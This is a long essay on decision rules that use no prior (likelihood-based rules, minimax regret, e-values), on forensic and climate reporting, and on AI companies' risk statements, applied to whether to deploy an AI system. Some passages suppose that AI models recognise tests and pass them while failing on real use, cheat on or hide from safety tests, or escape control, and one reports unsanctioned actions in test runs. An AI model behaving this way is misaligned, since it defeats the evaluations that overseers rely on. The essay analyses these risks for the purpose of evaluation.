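Cattaneo gives good reasons to take the rule seriously. It leads to the same decision whether we measure risk as a probability or as odds. Unlike minimax, it lets evidence change the decision. In one standard problem, estimating how much of the variation in measurements comes from differences between groups, it had a lower expected error than three usual methods whatever the true values were. But Cattaneo (2005), in *Likelihood-Based Statistical Decisions*, also warned that any rule that uses only the likelihood of the actual data can have arbitrarily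 bad error rates in some problems.

The rule would also worry a regulator because costs that the company can't avoid affect its choice, when they shouldn't. Suppose the company owes $400,000 in legal costs whether it deploys or delays. Deployment then has a weighted loss of (θL + $400,000) × (1 − θ)^300, which is largest at θ = 0, where it equals $400,000. Delay has a weighted loss of $400,000 + D. The company would therefore deploy even if delay cost only one dollar.

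The other problem arises when we combine decisions. Suppose ten companies each have a different system with 300 clean trials, and D/L is 0.1% for all of them. If each system is considered separately, every one should wait. If one regulator considers all ten together and adds up the losses, the largest weighted loss from deploying them all is still about 0.12% of L, because it is very unlikely that ten bad systems would all have clean records. The loss from delaying them all is ten times D, or 1% of L, so the regulator should prefer deploying all ten to delaying them all. A Bayesian whose opinions about the systems were independent would get the same answer whether the systems were considered separately or together.

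Cattaneo discusses both features. He treats losses as meaningful only relative to each other, which is why adding a constant matters. He mentions a version that avoids this by adding up the relative likelihoods of exceeding each possible amount of loss, instead of taking the largest product. In our example, that version raises the break-even point to 1/301, or 0.33%, almost exactly the figure for a uniform prior. Another remedy is to measure losses as regret.

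### Minimax regret

The regret of an action is its cost minus the cost of the best action, given the true value of θ. If θ is 1%, deployment costs $1 million and delay costs $200,000, so deploying has a regret of $800,000. If θ is 0, delaying has a regret of $200,000. Under the minimax regret rule, the company chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. With no trials, the largest regret is L − D for deploying and D for delaying, so the company would deploy only if D were more than half of L.

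With 300 trials, the company can compare two plans: always delay, or deploy if the record is clean. We average each plan's regret over the possible trial results.

- If the company always delays, its largest regret is $200,000, which occurs at θ = 0.
- If it deploys after a clean record, its largest regret is about $67,000, which occurs at θ of about 0.5%. A worse system would cost more, but would be less likely to pass.

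Minimax regret therefore favours deployment after a clean record, and would do so whenever D/L is above 0.093%. (The company could reduce the largest regret slightly further by sometimes deciding at random.) Applying Cattaneo's rule to regrets instead of losses gives the same threshold, so among these rules only acting on the best-fitting θ permits deployment at a lower D/L. The threshold is also lower than under any of the common priors, whereas minimax applied to losses never permits deployment here.

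Manski recommends minimax regret to people who can't defend a prior. He argues that the largest regret measures how much worse our decisions are because we don't know the truth, and that we don't have to accept one hypothesis and act on it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that if a planner can give different people different treatments, minimax regret often favours giving some people one treatment and the rest another. Suppose all we know is that θ lies between 0 and 1%, and D/L is 0.2%. Under minimax regret, the company would deploy to 20% of users and delay for the rest. Its regret would be 0.16% of L at both ends of the range, compared with a maximum of 0.8% if it deployed to everyone and 0.2% if it delayed for everyone. Splitting users this way makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, but makes little sense if a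 single copy of the system could cause a catastrophe.

Regret also depends on which actions are available. Suppose a company can deploy a system, at a loss of 0 if it is safe and 10 if it is dangerous, or delay, at a loss of 6 either way. The largest regret is 4 for deploying and 6 for delaying, so the company should deploy. Now suppose it could also scrap the system, at a loss of 9 if the system is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. If the system is dangerous, deploying now loses 10 more than the best option, so the largest regret is 10 for deploying, 6 for delaying and 9 for scrapping. The company should now delay instead of deploying, even though it doesn't choose the new option. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) makes this dependence explicit by defining regret relative to a "menu" of actions as well as to beliefs.

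### Significance levels as choices about losses

Neyman and Pearson meant their tests to guide action, so we can judge the tests as decision rules. Manski does this with an invented cancer trial. Patients live one year on average with the usual treatment. A new treatment will give them either four months or five years. The trial has the conventional 5% chance of wrongly favouring the new treatment and 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

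In a problem like this, the regret of a test is the probability of an error multiplied by the loss from that error. If the new treatment is worse, the regret is 5% of eight months, or about 12 days of life. If it is better, the regret is 20% of four years, or over nine months. Reversing the two error rates would cut the largest regret to about two and a half months. Manski complains that the theory of testing doesn't justify the conventional error rates or account for how much patients lose when the test is wrong. The theory also handles only two options at a time, while doctors often have more. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that medical users of these tests rarely mention patients' welfare explicitly.

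The same criticism applies to the AI system. A company that deploys only after rejecting "θ is at least 0.2%" at the 5% level needs 1,497 clean trials. It would need the same number whether wrongly deploying the system was slightly worse than delaying it or a thousand times worse, because the 5% level is a convention.

We can instead choose the level from the losses. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a hypothesis of danger causes a fixed loss C₁ and wrongly keeping it causes a fixed loss C₂. Cattaneo shows that his rule then rejects the hypothesis if its relative likelihood is below C₂/C₁. A cutoff of 1/20 therefore suits a case where wrongly declaring a system safe is 20 times as bad as wrongly declaring it dangerous. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the cutoff is 1/1,000, and rejecting a θ of 1% or more takes 688 clean trials instead of 299.

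Some defenders of significance tests accept this. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) replies to Manski that users can choose a threshold that reflects the loss from each error while staying within the frequentist framework, and that decision theory need not replace testing. This answers the complaint about the conventional 5% threshold, but the test no longer reports the evidence neutrally, because people who disagree about the losses will disagree about whether the result is significant.

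They also have to settle the losses before seeing the data. If the company learns after the trials that a failure would do far more harm than it had thought, it can't switch to a stricter level, because the guarantee on error rates holds only for a level fixed in advance. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows that e-values avoid this problem. Let e be an e-value against the hypothesis of danger, and let b be the loss from a wrong deployment, in units of the average loss the company will tolerate. The company deploys only if e is at least b. If the system is dangerous, the company's loss is b when it deploys and zero otherwise, so the loss is never more than e. Since e averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so does the loss, even if the company chose b after seeing the data. With the e-value of 15 from the 300 clean trials in the earlier example, the company could deploy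 if b were 15 or less.

### Giang and Shenoy's theory

Cattaneo proposed his rule and then studied its properties, whereas Giang and Shenoy started from axioms about rational choice. They model their theory on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice with known probabilities, but the prize in Giang and Shenoy's lotteries depends on which hypothesis is true, and the only information about the hypotheses is their likelihoods.

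They define the likelihood of a set of hypotheses as that of its best-fitting member, which is also how Shafer defined Plausibility. Their axioms are roughly these:

1. A person can rank all lotteries consistently.
2. A lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is equivalent to a single lottery. To find the likelihood of a final prize, we multiply the likelihoods along each path to it and take the largest product.
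3. Replacing a prize with an equally good one makes no difference.
4. Every outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst possible outcomes.
5. Of two lotteries between the best and worst outcomes, one is at least as good as the other if its likelihood of the best outcome is at least as high and its likelihood of the worst is no higher.

With probabilities, we would add the paths to a prize in the second axiom. Taking the largest instead is what makes the theory different.

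Giang and Shenoy use an imagined bet to find the lottery in the fourth axiom. An arbiter picks one of two hypotheses by an unknown method and generates data from it. A player sees the data and may buy a ticket that pays $1 if the first hypothesis is true. Suppose the data favour that hypothesis by 4 to 1 and the player will pay at most 80 cents. For this player, a sure 80 cents is worth as much as a lottery in which the best outcome has a relative likelihood of 1 and the worst has a relative likelihood of 0.25. We can write this value as ⟨1, 0.25⟩.

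Giang and Shenoy proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if such pairs represent those preferences. We value an action by multiplying each outcome's pair by that outcome's likelihood, then taking the largest number in each position. This is like calculating expected utility with maximums instead of sums. The better action has the higher first number or the lower second one.

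They apply this to a manufacturer that services broken clocks. Cleaning a clock costs $0.20 and replacing its works costs $0.50. If the works are damaged, cleaning fails and they must then be replaced, for a total of $0.70. Damage is seven times as likely as dirt to stop a clock completely, while two other symptoms are two and five times as likely with dirt as with damage. Under their theory, the manufacturer should replace the works of stopped clocks and clean the others. Under minimax, it would replace the works of every clock. A Bayesian would agree with Giang and Shenoy if the prior probability of dirt was between 25% and 82%.

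For the AI system, we take the best outcome to be no failures and the worst to be a failure on every use. Under the theory, deployment is then the better choice if D/L is above 0.12%, which matches Cattaneo's figure to two significant digits.

This method isn't entirely free of priors. Giang and Shenoy point out that a player's price for a ticket implies a prior, since someone who will pay 50 cents when the data favour neither hypothesis is betting as if each had a probability of 50%. They interpret the price as reflecting the player's attitude to ambiguity, with a pessimist paying less than 50 cents and an optimist more. In the deployment example, this attitude cancels out unless it is extreme, because it affects the value of deploying and of delaying in the same proportion, but it matters a good deal when the catastrophe is all-or-nothing.

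### Composite hypotheses about AI

Using the best-fitting theory to represent "AI will cause a catastrophe" avoids having to weight the separate theories, but it can prevent evidence from affecting the decision.

Suppose a government can either continue AI development, with a loss of L if AI causes a catastrophe and no loss otherwise, or pause it, with a loss of D. Before choosing, it will learn whether newer models cheat less in safety tests. In the earlier invented example, the probability that they cheat less was 0.9 under concealment, 0.2 under open misbehaviour and 0.5 if there will be no catastrophe. The probabilities that they don't cheat less are therefore 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5.

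If the models cheat less, the best-fitting hypothesis is concealment, and if they don't, it is open misbehaviour. Either way, some theory of catastrophe has a relative likelihood of 1, so under Cattaneo's rule the largest weighted loss from continuing is L. The government should therefore pause whenever D is below L, as it would under minimax with no evidence. The test can't change the decision because "catastrophe" includes a theory that fits each result.

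Including a single theory that clean tests can't count against has the same effect. Suppose the AI system recognises tests, passes them all and then fails on every real use. Under this theory, 300 clean trials have a likelihood of 1 and deploying causes a loss of L, so the company should again delay whenever D is below L, instead of deploying once D/L is above 0.12%. A Bayesian could include the same theory with a small prior. If that prior is 1 in 10,000 and the rest of the probability follows the Jeffreys prior, the break-even value of D/L after 300 clean trials rises only from 0.17% to 0.47%.

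Cattaneo lets people multiply the likelihoods by a "prior likelihood" that makes some hypotheses less plausible from the start. If the government gives each theory of catastrophe a weight of 0.01 relative to no catastrophe, then after hearing that models cheat less, it should pause only if D is below 1.8% of L. These weights needn't add up to 1, but they are as hard to justify as a prior, and the decision depends almost entirely on them.

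### Must every sensible rule have a prior?

Bayesians object to any attempt to do without priors, on the grounds that anyone who acts sensibly acts as if they had one. Call a plan admissible if no other plan does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under some. Nobody should knowingly use an inadmissible plan. By Wald's complete class theorem, as stated in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), under certain conditions every admissible plan is either one that a Bayesian with some prior would choose or a limit of such plans.

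To see why, suppose that θ is either 0.1% or 1%, and consider four plans for the company with D at $200,000.

| Plan | Expected loss if θ = 0.1% | Expected loss if θ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Always deploy | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always delay | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Deploy only after a clean record | $126,000 | $239,000 |
| Deploy only after a failure | $174,000 | $961,000 |

Whichever hypothesis is true, deploying only after a failure is worse than deploying only after a clean record, so it is inadmissible. The other three plans are admissible, and which one is best depends on the prior probability of θ = 0.1%. Always delaying has the lowest average loss if that probability is below 35%, deploying only after a clean record if it is between 35% and 97%, and always deploying if it is above 97%.

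*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains that the general proof uses the same idea. If we plot each plan as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses, the plans and their random mixtures fill a region without dents. The admissible plans lie on its lower-left edge. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the whole region lies on one side, and the slope of the line gives the prior for which the plan at that point is best.

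The theorem has exceptions. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that some admissible plans match no ordinary prior if the range of hypotheses is unlimited or the losses are discontinuous, and that a Bayesian plan can be inadmissible. These exceptions matter little here, since the deployment example meets the theorem's conditions.

A better reply is that the theorem shows only that some prior would lead a Bayesian to choose the same plan, which is true even of the plan of always delaying. The company can choose a plan because its worst regret is low, and then discover that the matching prior is, say, 60%. It needn't believe the 60%, and the theorem doesn't show that this prior is any better supported than another.

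The philosopher Kyburg (1977), in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, applied this point to every method. If we can adjust the priors, losses and error rates freely, then minimax, minimax regret, significance tests and Bayesian methods can each justify any admissible plan, so none of them gives any guidance. If we fix these numbers, the methods may lead to different plans. Kyburg thought that evidence should limit the priors to a range, and that rules such as minimax regret could then be used to choose among the remaining plans. This seems the most reasonable use for such rules, although for AI the range of priors would be very wide.

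### Changing one's mind predictably

Bayesians also object that people without priors can make inconsistent choices over time. Suppose the government that has to continue or pause follows Giang and Shenoy with a neutral attitude to ambiguity. Before the safety test, it treats catastrophe as if it had a 50% chance, so it continues if a pause costs 60% of L. If it then learns that newer models cheat less, the likelihoods are 0.9 for catastrophe and 0.5 for no catastrophe, which it treats like a 64% chance of catastrophe. If it learns the opposite, the likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.5, which it treats like a 62% chance. Either way, it will now pause.

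The government therefore knows in advance that it will change its mind whatever the test shows. The government might even pay not to see the result. A Bayesian can't be in this position, because their posteriors must average to their prior.

Cattaneo's rule has a related problem. Before the 300 trials, a company with no information would follow minimax and reject any plan that could lead to deployment. After a clean record, with D/L at 0.2%, the same company would deploy. Cattaneo acknowledges that judging plans in advance and judging actions afterwards can give different answers. He prefers to judge afterwards because it is much simpler and uses only the data actually observed.

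People can choose consistently without a prior in some cases. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) identifies which ways of valuing an action keep a person's later choices consistent with their plans when they know nothing about which outcome will occur. That result covers only total ignorance, and the government's problem arises once it learns something.

Manski replies more broadly that the probabilities in Savage's theorem need not have any connection with reality. Predictable reversals are a fault in a decision rule, but a company choosing between the Jeffreys prior and minimax regret should probably care more about the losses each could lead to than about consistency.

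Methods that weight hypotheses by likelihood also assume that the thing being tested stays the same. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) combines such weights with regret, and warns against updating them when each toss uses a coin with a different bias. An AI company that releases a new model every few months is in a similar position, so it can't simply add this year's clean trials to last year's.

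### Extreme losses

When a failure would be catastrophic, all of these rules depend on hypotheses that the trials have barely tested. If each failure cost $1 trillion instead of $100,000, and delay still cost $200,000, D/L would be 2 in 10 billion. The company would then need about 15 billion clean trials before deploying if it acted on the upper bound, 5 billion with the uniform prior, 2.5 billion with the Jeffreys prior, 1.8 billion with Cattaneo's rule and 1.4 billion with minimax regret.

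With only 300 clean trials, it should delay under all of these rules, because the trials can't rule out values of θ that make deployment much worse than delay. If θ is 1 in 100 million, the expected loss from deployment is 50 times that from delay, but if θ is 1 in a trillion, deployment is much better. The 300 trials favour the safer value by only 1.000003 to 1. An engineer with a good theoretical reason to believe the safer value could reasonably deploy, but that decision would rest almost entirely on the theory.

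Extreme losses can also come from hypotheses that the trials seem to refute. Suppose that ordinary failures cost $100,000 each, as before, but a system with a failure chance of 5% or more would escape control and cause a loss of $1 quadrillion. Delay now costs $2 million. A company that acts on the 95% bound will deploy, because it ignores every θ above 0.99%. Under Cattaneo's rule, it must consider a θ of 5%, which has a relative likelihood of about 2 in 10 million. The loss weighted by that likelihood is about $208 million, so the company should delay. The expected loss from escape is $197 million under the uniform prior and about $28 million under the Jeffreys prior, so a Bayesian using either prior would also delay.

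Ignoring a possible loss of $1 quadrillion because it lies beyond a conventional cutoff seems wrong. But the figure of 2 in 10 million depends on the statistical model being right. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the grading program would have recorded no failures whatever the system answered, a system with a θ of 5% would have had about a 1% chance of a clean record. The weighted loss under Cattaneo's rule would then be $10 trillion instead of $208 million.

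## How courts, climate panels and AI regulators use such reports

Experts who report evidence without a prior leave someone else to supply one. In a criminal trial, the judge or jurors do this, and forensic scientists have spent decades working out how to report evidence to them. Climate scientists more often choose the prior themselves and show how much it affects their results.

### Likelihood ratios in court

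In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline for experts who report to courts. The expert considers at least two propositions, usually one from the prosecution and one from the defence, and estimates how probable the findings are under each. The report gives the ratio of the two probabilities. Experts should not say how probable either proposition is, because that also depends on alibis, witnesses and other evidence that the court has to weigh. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), ENFSI wants nearly sixty laboratories to work this way. The Dutch institute has done so since 2010.

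The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives an example in which investigators want to know whether something happened in a living room or a bedroom. The expert reports that the recovered fibres provide 50 times more support for the living room. An expert who is less sure could report a range, such as 10 to 100 times. It would be wrong to write that the living room is 50 times more probable than the bedroom, because a court that had good reason to consider the bedroom 100 times more probable beforehand should still favour it by 2 to 1.

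Many laboratories translate the ratio into words, but they use different scales. The table compares an example scale from the ENFSI guideline with the Dutch institute's scale and one from SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis.

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI | Netherlands | SWGDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Weak support | Slightly more probable | Limited support |
| 50 | Moderate support | More probable | Limited support |
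| 500 | Moderately strong support | Appreciably more probable | Moderate support |
| 5,000 | Strong support | Appreciably more probable | Moderate support |
| 500,000 | Very strong support | Far more probable | Strong support |

Royall would have called a ratio of 50 strong evidence. SWGDAM acknowledges that such scales are conventions that people reach by consensus.

*Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) advises experts never to report a verbal rating alone, partly because nobody can combine "moderate support" from one expert with "strong support" from another. It suggests that experts also show how the evidence would change several prior probabilities, and state what the result does not mean. A likelihood ratio of 50, for example, would raise a probability of 1% to 34% and a probability of 50% to 98%. The court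 can then see the effect of the prior without the expert having to choose one.

### Whose likelihood ratio?

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US standards agency NIST, doubt that an expert can supply the likelihood ratio and leave only the prior odds to the court. Their 2016 paper, *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, draws on the statistician Dennis Lindley, who applied Bayes' rule to forensic evidence in 1977. In Lindley's account, a juror multiplies her own prior odds by her own likelihood ratio. If she uses the expert's ratio instead, she is combining two people's opinions, which Bayesian decision theory does not justify.

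The 300 clean trials of the AI system have a forensic parallel. Suppose fibres from a crime scene match a suspect's coat. If the fibres came from the coat, a match was certain. If they came from somewhere else, the probability of a match depends on how common such fibres are, and none of the 300 garments in the expert's database contains them.

| How the expert estimates the chance of a coincidental match | Likelihood ratio |
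|---|---|
| 95% upper confidence bound | About 100 |
| Uniform prior | 302 |
| Jeffreys prior | 602 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior | About 30,000 |

On ENFSI's scale, the last expert would report "very strong support" and the others "moderately strong support", even though they all used the same database. The experts leave the prior for guilt to the court but still have to choose a prior for the frequency of the fibres. Experts who report DNA matches have less freedom in this choice, because they can use the measured frequencies of many genetic variants.

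In the published version of their paper, Iyer and Lund (2017) propose that experts show how much the likelihood ratio depends on their assumptions. The expert arranges sets of assumptions in a lattice, from strictest to loosest, and calculates the range of ratios each set allows. The ranges widen as the assumptions weaken, forming what they call an uncertainty pyramid. Iyer and Lund demonstrate the method on the refractive index of glass and on scores from fingerprint-comparison software.

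Gittelson and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, think that Lund and Iyer misunderstand the method. They reply that everyone already agrees a court should not accept an expert's ratio without further consideration, so the disagreement seems smaller than it sounds. A court can question an expert about a ratio and the data behind it, but to do this well it needs to see the range of reasonable values, which a single number doesn't show.

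### How lay people read the ratios

Jurors often change their minds less than the likelihood ratio implies. Martire and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, gave 494 people a summary of a theft trial in which an expert's evidence pointed to guilt with low, moderate or high strength. A second experiment with 411 people added evidence that pointed to innocence. In both experiments, people changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule required. When the evidence supported guilt only weakly, many became less convinced of guilt, especially if the expert had used words instead of numbers. They may have expected a stronger result from an expert witness and taken "weak support" as a sign that the prosecution had a weak case.

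*Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) compared likelihood ratios with random match probabilities, which give the chance that an unrelated person or object would match. The 541 participants responded to the strength of DNA evidence whichever format the expert used. Their verdicts reflected the strength of shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave random match probabilities. Many participants also confused the probability of a match with the probability that the suspect was the source of the evidence.

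Judges have also had trouble with likelihood ratios. In the English case *R v T* (2010), a footwear examiner testified that there was "moderate" scientific support for a pair of trainers having left marks at a murder scene. He based the word on a likelihood ratio of about 100, which he had calculated in his notes but left out of his report. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and objected to using such formulas where the underlying statistics were unreliable. The court had reason to worry about a calculation that the jury never saw, but many forensic scientists criticised it for misunderstanding likelihood ratios.

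Policymakers would probably have the same difficulties with a likelihood report on AI. A likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of danger might even reassure some who had expected a larger one.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Frame and colleagues (2005) showed in *Constraining climate forecasts* that the probabilities estimated for its possible values depended critically on the researchers' priors.

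To see why, let λ (lambda) be the extra heat that Earth loses to space for each degree of warming, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide traps roughly 4 watts per square metre, so Earth stops warming when the sensitivity, S, satisfies

S = 4 / λ

Suppose the observations give a bell-shaped likelihood curve for λ, centred on 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Before seeing the observations, one researcher treats all values of λ as equally probable, while another treats all values of S as equally probable. Both assume S is at most 20°C.

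| Prior | Probability that S is above 6°C |
|---|---|
| Uniform in λ | 5% |
| Uniform in S | 28% |

The uniform prior for S makes high sensitivities more probable because the values of S from 10°C to 20°C correspond to a small range of λ, from 0.4 to 0.2. The prior's upper limit also matters. If the second researcher assumes S is at most 10°C, the probability falls from 28% to 19%.

Frame and colleagues suggested choosing the prior to suit the purpose of the forecast. For example, someone predicting warming this century can use a prior uniform over that warming. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the same observations can then yield different probabilities for the same climate sensitivity in two forecasts with different purposes.

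Sherwood and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, kept the evidence and the prior apart. They calculated separate likelihoods from three sources:

- studies of the processes that amplify or reduce warming, such as changes in clouds
- the warming since the nineteenth century
- climates of the distant past, including the last ice age

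They judged these sources to be largely independent, so they multiplied the likelihoods and then applied a prior. Their main calculation gave a 66% range for S of 2.6–3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3–4.7°C. When they tried other priors and changed other assumptions, the 90% range stayed within 2.0–5.7°C. A reader with a different prior can redo the calculation from the likelihoods.

Nic Lewis (2022) used the same equations in *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence*, but he calculated the prior by a mathematical rule, corrected what he considered errors in the likelihoods and replaced some of the input values. His 90% range was 1.55–3.2°C, with a median of 2.16°C. Publishing likelihoods didn't end the dispute, because Lewis changed much more than the prior, but it did make clear which equations, data and priors the two sides disagreed about. The debate over p(doom) would be considerably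 better if its disagreements were this clear.

AI researchers can't yet fully copy this method, because they have no equivalent of the physical equations that climate scientists use to calculate how probable a cold ice age is at each value of S.

### Two scales at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses one scale for probability and another for confidence. On the probability scale, "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The IPCC calls these terms "likelihoods", but they express probabilities of claims, not likelihoods in the statistical sense. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. The IPCC says it should not be treated as a probability.

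The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) puts the very likely (90%) range of climate sensitivity at 2–5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end. The confidence ratings show that the evidence against very low values is better than the evidence against very high ones, which the range alone would not show. Lohn's two questions for AI experts, about the evidence for and against a catastrophe, have much the same purpose.

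Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the IPCC*, found that readers gave the IPCC's probability terms, such as "very likely", less extreme probabilities than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the definitions. They recommended printing the numerical probabilities beside the words.

### Higher stakes, higher confidence

In *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill ask how a government should use both scales. They propose that decision-makers require more confidence when more is at stake. Each level of confidence has its own set of probabilities, and the sets are nested because we can be more confident in a wide range than in a narrow one. The decision-maker chooses a set according to the stakes, then applies a formal decision rule to it.

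Suppose scientists put the chance of a flood this year at 0.5–1% with medium confidence and at 0.2–5% with high confidence. A shopkeeper can pay $1,000 to move $50,000 worth of stock. A hospital can pay $1 million for barriers that would prevent $50 million in damage. Each precaution is worth its cost if the chance of a flood is above 2%.

The shopkeeper has little to lose, so he uses the medium-confidence range. Every probability in it is below 2%, so he leaves the stock where it is. The hospital uses the high-confidence range. If it wants to minimize its worst-case expected loss, it buys the barriers, because they cost $1 million and the expected loss without them could be as high as 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million. Both have the same scientific report and the same ratio of cost to damage, but they reasonably choose differently.

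Scientists can report ranges at several levels of confidence, and each reader can then pick the range that suits their decision. This way, scientists don't need to know the stakes. But somebody still has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires, and the IPCC's scale doesn't specify that.

The proposal is much less useful for human extinction. If the highest stakes require the highest confidence, the set of probabilities for AI catastrophe may range from almost 0% to almost 100%. A rule based on the worst case would then favour almost any precaution that worked, while a rule that accepts a precaution only if it is justified at every probability in the set would favour hardly any. The proposal seems better suited to decisions such as whether to give an AI system access to a company's files, where the stakes are limited and testers can collect enough evidence to narrow the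 range.

### What the EU's code accepts

Companies can choose to follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part about systemic risks, which are large-scale harms from the most capable models. Companies that sign the code agree to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each of these risks.

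The Code lets companies give the estimate in numbers or words, and it accepts a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or "other adequate formats". Its examples include a score of "moderate", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. With the last format, a company could report a 0.1–1% chance of €1–10 billion in damage, which implies an expected loss of between €1 million and €100 million.

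A likelihood ratio alone probably wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't estimate the probability of harm, but it could support such an estimate. CSET explains that companies should use findings from model tests and risk scenarios when they assess probability and severity. The Code also asks them to report how they ran those tests, the results and at least five random samples from each test. A regulator could use this material to calculate likelihoods that the company hadn't reported.

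The Code also lets companies decide whether a risk is acceptable without estimating its probability. They can define tiers by what a model can do, if the tiers are measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must add a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or similar assessments that proved inaccurate in the past. This resembles a significance test more than a p(doom), because the company sets a limit and checks whether the evidence crosses it. It isn't an actual significance test, though, because the Code specifies no error rate.

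The Code applies the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment. Companies can forecast when a model will reach the next tier using either time ranges or probability distributions, and should state their assumptions. Openly stating a prior would therefore fit the rules well, but so would writing "moderate" and justifying it in words.

### How AI companies word risk

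Anthropic describes the risk from its models mainly in words. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it argued that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible". In June it corrected the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, where it had written "low" for alignment risk but "very low" in a later section (Anthropic, 2026).

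By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The IPCC uses separate scales, so more uncertainty would normally reduce confidence, while evidence of danger would raise the probability. On Anthropic's single scale, a reader can't tell how much of the change came from signs of danger rather than weaker evidence of safety. Still, raising the reported risk in response to uncertainty seems safer than letting poor data lower it, as satellite operators can.

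Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives more of the reasoning. One of its claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a model having seriously wrong aims in most situations without anyone noticing, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim:

- experience with earlier models suggests that it is "unlikely"
- experience with training models to be misaligned on purpose suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely"
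- the way Anthropic trained these models makes it "somewhat unlikely"
- the alignment assessment of the models makes it "unlikely"

Each line ends in a probability word, so each already contains some prior, which makes them hard to combine. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and the four lines are independent. If someone reached each figure by starting from 50%, every line is evidence against misalignment, and together they reduce its probability from 50% to 1.8%. If they started from 20% each time, the lines that ended at 20% changed nothing, and the lines that ended at 35% were evidence for misalignment, which together raise its probability from 20% to 54%.

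Anthropic surely doesn't intend the second reading. But an outsider could rule it out if Anthropic stated how much more probable each finding would be without misalignment than with it, as Sherwood and colleagues did for climate sensitivity. Anthropic could still publish its own prior, perhaps based on its experience with earlier models, and readers could replace it with their own.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied more on capability thresholds. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability. It took precautions even though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. This put the burden of proof on the claim that the system was safe, much as an equivalence test does. Google DeepMind compares its models with "critical capability levels", and reported in November 2025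 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of them. Neither statement gives a probability of harm, which would also depend on how many people tried to misuse the model and what safeguards they faced.

### Sorting the statements

The table classifies some recent statements about AI and, for comparison, the forensic example.

| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| An Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News) | Probability |
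| Unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely" (Anthropic) | Probability, in words |
| Claude Sonnet 5 poses "very low" alignment risk, but more than earlier Sonnet models | Probability, in words, with a ranking |
| The fibres give 50 times more support for the living room than the bedroom (University of Dundee) | Likelihood ratio |
| Novices with AI did not do significantly better in the laboratory (p = 0.759) | Significance result |
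| Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs | None, but usable for a likelihood function or a test |
| Gemini 3 Pro has not reached a critical capability level | None: a capability threshold |
| AI could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures | None: a possibility |

The statement about Sonnet 5 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The last statement is a warning Anthropic gave investors before selling shares to the public, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). The warning implies only that the danger is possible. None of the AI statements in the table is a likelihood ratio.

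### What regulators and auditors could do

A regulator can compare a probability with an acceptable limit or use it to weigh costs and benefits. Before that, an auditor should ask for the prior and the evidence behind it, and for the number that each word such as "unlikely" stands for. If a company had to fix those numbers in advance, the auditor could also check its record on claims that can be tested later, such as whether a model will pass a certain test within a year. About a tenth of the things a company calls 10% probable should happen. Such a record would be little help in judging the company's estimates of catastrophic risk, but a company that had misjudged its own models' abilities would deserve less trust.

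An auditor can use a ranking of models by risk even if people disagree about how low a "very low" risk is. The auditor can ask which measurements made Sonnet 5 look riskier than its predecessors, and whether the company applied stricter safeguards as a result.

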